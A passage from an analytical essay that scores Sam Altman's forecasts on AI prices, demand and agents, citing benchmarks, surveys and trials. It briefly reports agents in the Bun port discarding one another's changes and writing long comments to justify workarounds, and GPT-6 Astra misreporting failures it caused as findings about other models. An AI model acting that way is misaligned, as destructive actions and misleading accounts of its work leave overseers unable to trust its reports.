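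Prices for older abilities seem to be falling more slowly. The asset manager GSFM (2026) put the price of GPT-4's level at $0.05 per million tokens in January 2026. That is a 3.6-fold fall in 11 months from the February 2025 price of $0.18. The comparison is loose because GSFM does not name the model or the benchmark, but it is consistent with the slow falls in the MIT team's lowest band.

Price cuts on an existing model are clearer evidence, since its ability stays the same. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%, a fivefold fall in one step. But a price war can produce such cuts without any gain in efficiency. Phillips (2026) notes in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the cost of renting AI chips rose during 2026 while token prices fell. Sellers cannot keep cutting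 token prices for long while chip rental costs rise, unless better software makes up the difference.

Altman's forecast of a tenfold yearly fall therefore looks somewhat too fast, but it is of the right order of magnitude. For demanding scores, the best-supported range is a 5- to 10-fold fall per year, with his figure at the top.

### Why the best models can still cost more

Many customers have seen their AI bills rise, which can happen even when the price of a given level of capability is falling. Suppose an older model answers a question with 2,000 tokens at $10 per million, for 2 cents. A newer one charges $5 per million but uses 100,000 tokens to reason, so its answer costs 50 cents. The price per token has halved, but each answer costs 25 times as much. If the newer model solves problems that the older one could not, the price of a given level of capability has not risen.

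Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running whichever model held the record on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year. In an extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run its o3 model at a high setting on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles. When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of a run constant, scores on GPQA Diamond improved at only about half the usual rate, so higher spending accounted for roughly half of the progress on that benchmark. It accounted for a much smaller share on AIME and SWE-bench Verified.

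In Observation 2, Altman claims that the price of a given level of AI ability falls tenfold a year. That discount would go to people who are content with last year's abilities, but not to those who always want the best model.

### Use and spending

Altman adds that lower prices "lead to much more use". Economists measure this response with the price elasticity of demand. If the price falls from P₀ to P₁ and use rises from Q₀ to Q₁, the elasticity can be written as ln(Q₁/Q₀) ÷ ln(P₀/P₁). An elasticity of 0 means that use does not respond to price. At 1, halving the price doubles use, so spending stays the same. Spending grows as prices fall only if the elasticity is above 1.

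Altman's wording is easy to satisfy, because a tenfold price cut would roughly triple use even with an elasticity of just 0.5. Investors need an elasticity above 1, so that total spending rises as prices fall. They often invoke the Jevons paradox, the nineteenth-century economist William Stanley Jevons's argument that more efficient use of coal would increase demand for it.

Use has risen sharply. *Jevons Paradox in AI* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Google processes 330 times as many tokens as it did two years ago, which is growth of about 18-fold a year. EconoTimes' *OpenRouter Paid Token Use Rose 44-Fold as Average Prices Fell* (2026) covers OpenRouter, a platform that gives developers access to about 400 models. It reports that paid use there grew 44-fold between early January and mid-November 2026, while the average price fell 83%. Spending rose 7.6-fold. These figures imply an elasticity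 of about 2.1 for the whole period.

The response weakened during the year, from an elasticity of 5.5 in the second quarter to 1.2 in the fourth, according to the same article. Ramp, which manages corporate spending, saw a similar change among American businesses. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) quotes Ramp's lead economist, Ara Kharazian, who said that in August and September, for the first time, token use rose while spending stayed flat (an elasticity of 1).

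The October figures were similar, with spending up 1.65% and the average price down 21%, according to Kharazian (2026) in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*. If both figures cover the same purchases, use grew by about 29% and the elasticity was just under 1.1. In the latest four weeks of the OpenRouter data discussed by Kedrosky (2026) in *Chart of the Day*, use rose 39% and spending hardly moved, so the elasticity was again about 1. Kedrosky therefore goes too far in saying that it is approaching zero.

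None of these figures isolates the effect of price. Models improved during 2026 and firms gave agents longer tasks, so use would have grown even if prices had stayed the same. An elasticity of 5.5 would mean that a 10% price cut raises use by almost 80%, which is hard to believe as a response to price alone.

The price indexes have a related weakness. They average over whatever customers buy, so they fall when customers switch to weaker models, even if no seller changes a price. Silicon Data's index fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May 2026 to below $1 in October, and Ramp's fell 48% from its February peak of $1.22. Roytburg reports that frontier models' share of use on Ramp dropped from about 53% to 45% between early August and September. Selland (2026) found in *Are Frontier Models Overshooting?* that about 80% of tokens on OpenRouter went to models that charge under $1 per million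 input tokens.

Agents also lower the average price because they reread the same material many times, and sellers charge much less for input that is cached, or stored from an earlier step. Suppose a firm buys 10 million tokens at $3 per million, then adopts an agent that rereads another 30 million cached tokens at $0.30 per million. The firm now uses four times as many tokens, and its average price falls from $3 to $0.98 per million. An economist who saw only those totals would calculate an elasticity of about 1.2, although no price has changed.

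The averages can also understate how fast a given level of AI ability gets cheaper. If a seller replaces a model with a better one at the same price, the index stays flat even though the old level of ability now costs less. Because the averages can err in either direction, the halving of these indexes in 2026 neither confirms nor refutes the tenfold rate.

Kharazian told Phillips that the companies using AI most heavily were slowing their spending fastest, and that a fairly cheap model can now do a lot of the work. If he is right, these firms are paying less for results they once bought from frontier models, as Observation 2 would predict.

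## Testing the forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025

For Altman's forecast in "Reflections" to come true, two things had to happen by 31 December 2025. Companies had to be using AI agents for real work, and the agents had to be materially changing what those companies produced. The first can happen without the second. An insurer whose agent fills in a few forms a day is using it for real work, but probably sells no more policies as a result.

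### How much "may" matters

Altman gave no probability, so the forecast's Brier score depends heavily on the one a reader assigns. The score is B = (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

| Reading of "may" | Score if the forecast came true | Score if it failed |
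|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.49 | 0.09 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

If Altman meant a 30% chance, a failed forecast gets a smaller Brier penalty than a coin toss would. If he meant 90%, which is roughly how the headlines with "will" presented it, the penalty is nine times as large. Something near 60% seems the fairest reading, because chief executives don't often announce things they expect not to happen, but the sentence, which NDTV quotes, begins with "We believe".

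The single "may" also covers both conditions, so it is worth judging them separately. The chance of both can't exceed the chance of either. Someone who gave the use condition a 90% chance, and the output condition a two-in-three chance if agents were used, would give the pair 60%. If companies then used agents but their output changed little, the use forecast would have a squared error of 0.01 and the combined forecast 0.36.

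### Were companies using agents?

OpenAI released four notable agents in 2025. Operator, released in January, used a web browser by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. Deep research, in February, searched the web for up to half an hour and wrote a report with citations. Codex, in May, edited a customer's code in the cloud and proposed the changes for an engineer to approve. ChatGPT agent, in July, combined the abilities of Operator and deep research, and OpenAI shut down Operator soon afterwards.

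The general-purpose agents did badly at ordinary chores. OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, had said ChatGPT would start doing things like filling out paperwork and booking hotel rooms in 2025. Newport describes ChatGPT agent spending fourteen minutes failing to pick a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

Agents did much better at programming, as Newport concedes. He writes that Claude Code and Codex had become adept "in previous years", but Anthropic first released Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI launched the Codex agent three months later. Their success therefore came in the forecast year, which counts in Altman's favour. Anthropic said that Claude Code's annualised revenue had reached $1 billion by November, which suggests that most of the spending was not on trials.

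For *The State of AI in 2025*, the consultancy McKinsey surveyed almost 2,000 people in 105 countries in June and July about their organisations' use of AI. Of these, 88% worked for organisations that regularly used AI in at least one business function, but this includes chatbots and older kinds of AI. Only 23% said that their organisation was scaling up an agent somewhere, and another 39% said that it was experimenting with them. The share scaling up agents did not exceed 10% in any single function, such as marketing or IT.

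McKinsey's respondents come disproportionately from large companies, while the US Census Bureau surveys a representative sample of American businesses, most of them small. In autumn 2025, about one in ten of those businesses said they had used AI to produce goods or services in the previous two weeks. When the Bureau broadened the question to any business function, the share rose to a little under a fifth. The Bureau did not count agents separately, but if the ratio in McKinsey's survey (23 scaling up agents for every 88 using AI) held for these firms, between 3% and 5% of American businesses were using agents regularly. This estimate is probably too high, since small firms have fewer engineers to set agents up.

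In June 2025, Altman wrote in "The Gentle Singularity" that the year had "seen the arrival of agents that can do real cognitive work" and that writing code would never be the same. Critics disagreed at the end of the year. Gary Marcus, a long-standing sceptic about language models, told Newport that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools". Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, complained of "overpredictions" and preferred to speak of the "Decade of the Agent".

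Marcus and Karpathy were judging whether agents had become dependable digital employees in general. Altman had forecast only that the first agents would join the workforce, and programmers were using such agents every day. The use condition was therefore met by the deadline, though mostly in programming and in a minority of companies.

### Did agents change what companies produced?

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush et al., 2025) reports the year's best-known controlled trial, run by METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects that they knew well, and METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. Developers who could use AI usually worked in the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%), yet the developers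 believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. That error is a reason to distrust surveys in which people estimate their own gains.

The trial covered only the first half of 2025, before most companies had adopted coding agents. METR started a follow-up in August with 57 developers. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for developers who had taken part before and 4% less for new recruits, but both confidence intervals included zero. Many developers kept tasks out of the study because they didn't want to do them without AI. If AI halved the time on three of ten equally long tasks and made no difference to the other seven, the true saving would be 15%, but a developer who kept those three out would seem to have saved nothing. METR thought the real gains were probably larger than its estimates.

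The best evidence for Altman's forecast comes from Suproteem Sarkar, an economist at the University of Chicago. In *AI Agents, Productivity, and Higher-Order Thinking* (2025), he studied what happened when Cursor made its agent the default way to generate code. Companies that already used Cursor then merged 39% more code changes than the trend at companies without it would predict, and they did not have to reverse more of them. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that its own engineers who used Codex merged 70% more changes a week. Neither figure comes from a randomised trial, and OpenAI was advertising its own product. Merged changes are also only a step towards the software a company sells, and a team can raise the count by splitting its work into smaller pieces.

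Effects on whole firms are much harder to find. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI* (2026). About 70% of their firms used AI, but more than 80% reported no effect on employment or productivity over the previous three years. In McKinsey's survey, 39% reported some effect of AI on operating profit, and most of those put it below 5%. Both surveys cover all kinds of AI, so the effect of agents alone must be smaller.

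*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) links a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official data on pay and hours. Chatbots saved users about 3% of their time, but the effect on earnings and hours was close to zero, and the data rule out average effects above 1%. This suggests that small time savings can leave pay and hours almost unchanged, but the study doesn't test the forecast because it ends in 2024, before agents were common.

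Agents were also a long way from producing finished work alone outside programming. The Remote Labor Index, developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, measures how often an agent completes a freelance project well enough for a paying client to accept. According to *AI打工大排行* (2026), by the Chinese outlet 新智元, the index uses 240 projects from the freelancing site Upwork, in fields from architecture to animation. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and human judges compare each agent's result with the professional's. When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

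By the deadline, agents had probably increased the amount of code that many software companies wrote, but nobody had shown that they had materially changed the goods and services that companies sold. If "output" means those goods and services, as it ordinarily does, the condition failed and a 60% forecast scores 0.36. The forecast scores 0.16 if merged code counts as output, because the condition was then met. The ordinary meaning seems better because customers don't pay for merged changes, but Sarkar's result makes the failure less clear than Newport's "none of that ended up happening" suggests.

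### The software engineer in 2026

Altman described a software engineering agent that would be like a junior colleague, able to handle tasks of up to a couple of days but unevenly skilled and in need of close supervision. He gave no date for it, so his description can only be compared with today's agents.

The length of tasks that agents can complete has grown fastest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) gave OpenAI's o3 a 50% time horizon of about 110 minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached nearly five hours in November 2025. According to Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), METR's November 2026 update finds that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks of about a work week. Faisal gives a doubling time of 3.6 months. At that rate, Opus 4.5's horizon would have grown to about 30 hours by the time GPT-6 Astra came out in September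 2026, which roughly agrees with METR's finding.

The exact length of the time horizons is less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for errors in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Even if a 40-hour horizon is too high by that factor, the corrected figure is about 17 hours, just over Altman's couple of working days.

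Agents' time horizons are far shorter on real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares an estimate based on METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. For tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, the trend gives 26.7 hours at the start of September 2026. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's of about 9 minutes. The 26.7 hours is extrapolated from ECI scores rather than measured, so the exact ratios deserve little trust, but a gap this large is hard to dismiss. METR cautions that its tasks resemble work for a new hire or outside contractor who knows nothing about the project, and that agents do worse on messier tasks.

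Jarred Sumner's port of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript, is an example of what supervision can look like. Over 11 days in May 2026, he had Claude translate 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. The computing would have cost around $165,000 at list prices. Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

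Sumner first spent about three hours working out with Claude how to map Zig patterns onto Rust, then tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude ran at once. For each copy that wrote code, at least two others checked that code for faults. Sumner spent most of the 11 days reading their output, and when something went wrong he usually changed the instructions instead of correcting the code by hand. Early on, the agents disrupted one another's work with commands that shelved or discarded changes. Later, some wrote suspiciously long comments to justify workarounds, and he told the reviewers to reject those. The port introduced 19 known faults into Bun, all of which have since been fixed.

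Three engineer-years is about 6,000 working hours, but the port doesn't show that Claude has a 6,000-hour time horizon. METR counts a job as one long task only if it can't easily be split, and Sumner could split much of his by file. He also had an existing program to copy and a test suite with more than a million checks, which few projects have. Even so, the port is close to what Altman described, because one engineer supervised dozens of agents and finished a job that his company would otherwise never have attempted.

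Better models also need less of the supervisor's time. In a small randomised pilot, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a model. Those using Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those using Opus 4.6 reached in eight. The pilot had no group working without AI, so the 1.8-fold gain is only the difference between two generations of models.

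Altman's warning about uneven skill has held up too. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of them useful. In October 2026, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, and the best two met 65% of the criteria it applies to staff. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a finding about the models being tested, whereas a careful junior researcher would probably have checked the limit first.

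When Hong repeated the test in November with newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, again none met the staff standard on any task. The result makes agents look a little further from replacing anyone than they are, because Epoch AI had already removed a simple chart-making task that Fable 5.1 usually got right at the first attempt. Early in 2026, agents had still failed at simpler chores. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher tried agents released in 2025 on his own work, and ChatGPT Atlas could not finish moving an article to another website because it had trouble with the footnotes.

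Agents have improved just as quickly at freelance work, though from a lower start. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* puts Fable 5 at 15.8% on the Remote Labor Index, six times the best score at launch. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1%, an earlier figure from a run that US export controls interrupted after 218 projects. Fable 5 would have scored 14.6% even if it had failed the remaining 22. Part of the rise comes from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticises each draft and sends it back for revision. The Center also found that agents were no worse at projects that took people longer, so outside programming, the time a task takes a person is a poor guide to whether an agent can do it.

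People who have used the newest models at length are more impressed than these scores suggest. Latent Space, a publication for AI engineers, ran more than 20 billion tokens through GPT-6 Astra and called it one of the first "fully capable AI Engineers". The business professor Ethan Mollick thinks that Fable 5.2 almost matches most experts at most intellectual work on a computer (*Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, 2026). He adds that its remaining weaknesses are no longer simple errors and are harder to describe.

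Altman's description, including the need for supervision and the surprising failures, fits the agents of late 2026 on programming tasks with clear instructions and good tests. It does not yet fit engineering work that depends on judgement, such as deciding what to build or noticing that a result makes no sense. The similar agents he imagines in every field of knowledge work are further off, since even Fable 5 fails more than four-fifths of the freelance projects.

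### How much a late arrival should count

Agents may have met the output condition in 2026, at least at AI companies. Newsroom America mentions a heavily redacted METR study that found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. If so, agents are now materially changing at least one company's output, less than a year after the deadline.

A Brier score for a single deadline is the same whether a forecast comes true a month late or never. Adding up the scores for several deadlines avoids this. Suppose a forecaster had given the output condition a 60% chance of coming true by the end of 2025, 80% by the end of 2026 and 90% by the end of 2027. If it came true in 2026, the scores would be 0.36, 0.04 and 0.01, for a total of 0.41. If it had still not come true by the end of 2027, the total would be 1.81. Both totals include the 0.36 for 2025, so a late outcome still worsens the score,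 but by much less than one that hasn't happened by the last deadline.

Altman gave no probabilities for later years, so he can't claim the lower total. His dated forecast about output was still wrong, though probably by about a year rather than the decade that Karpathy's phrase suggests. An error of a year matters little to someone deciding whether to take agents seriously, but it could be expensive for a company that cut its hiring in January 2025 because it expected agents to do the work by December.
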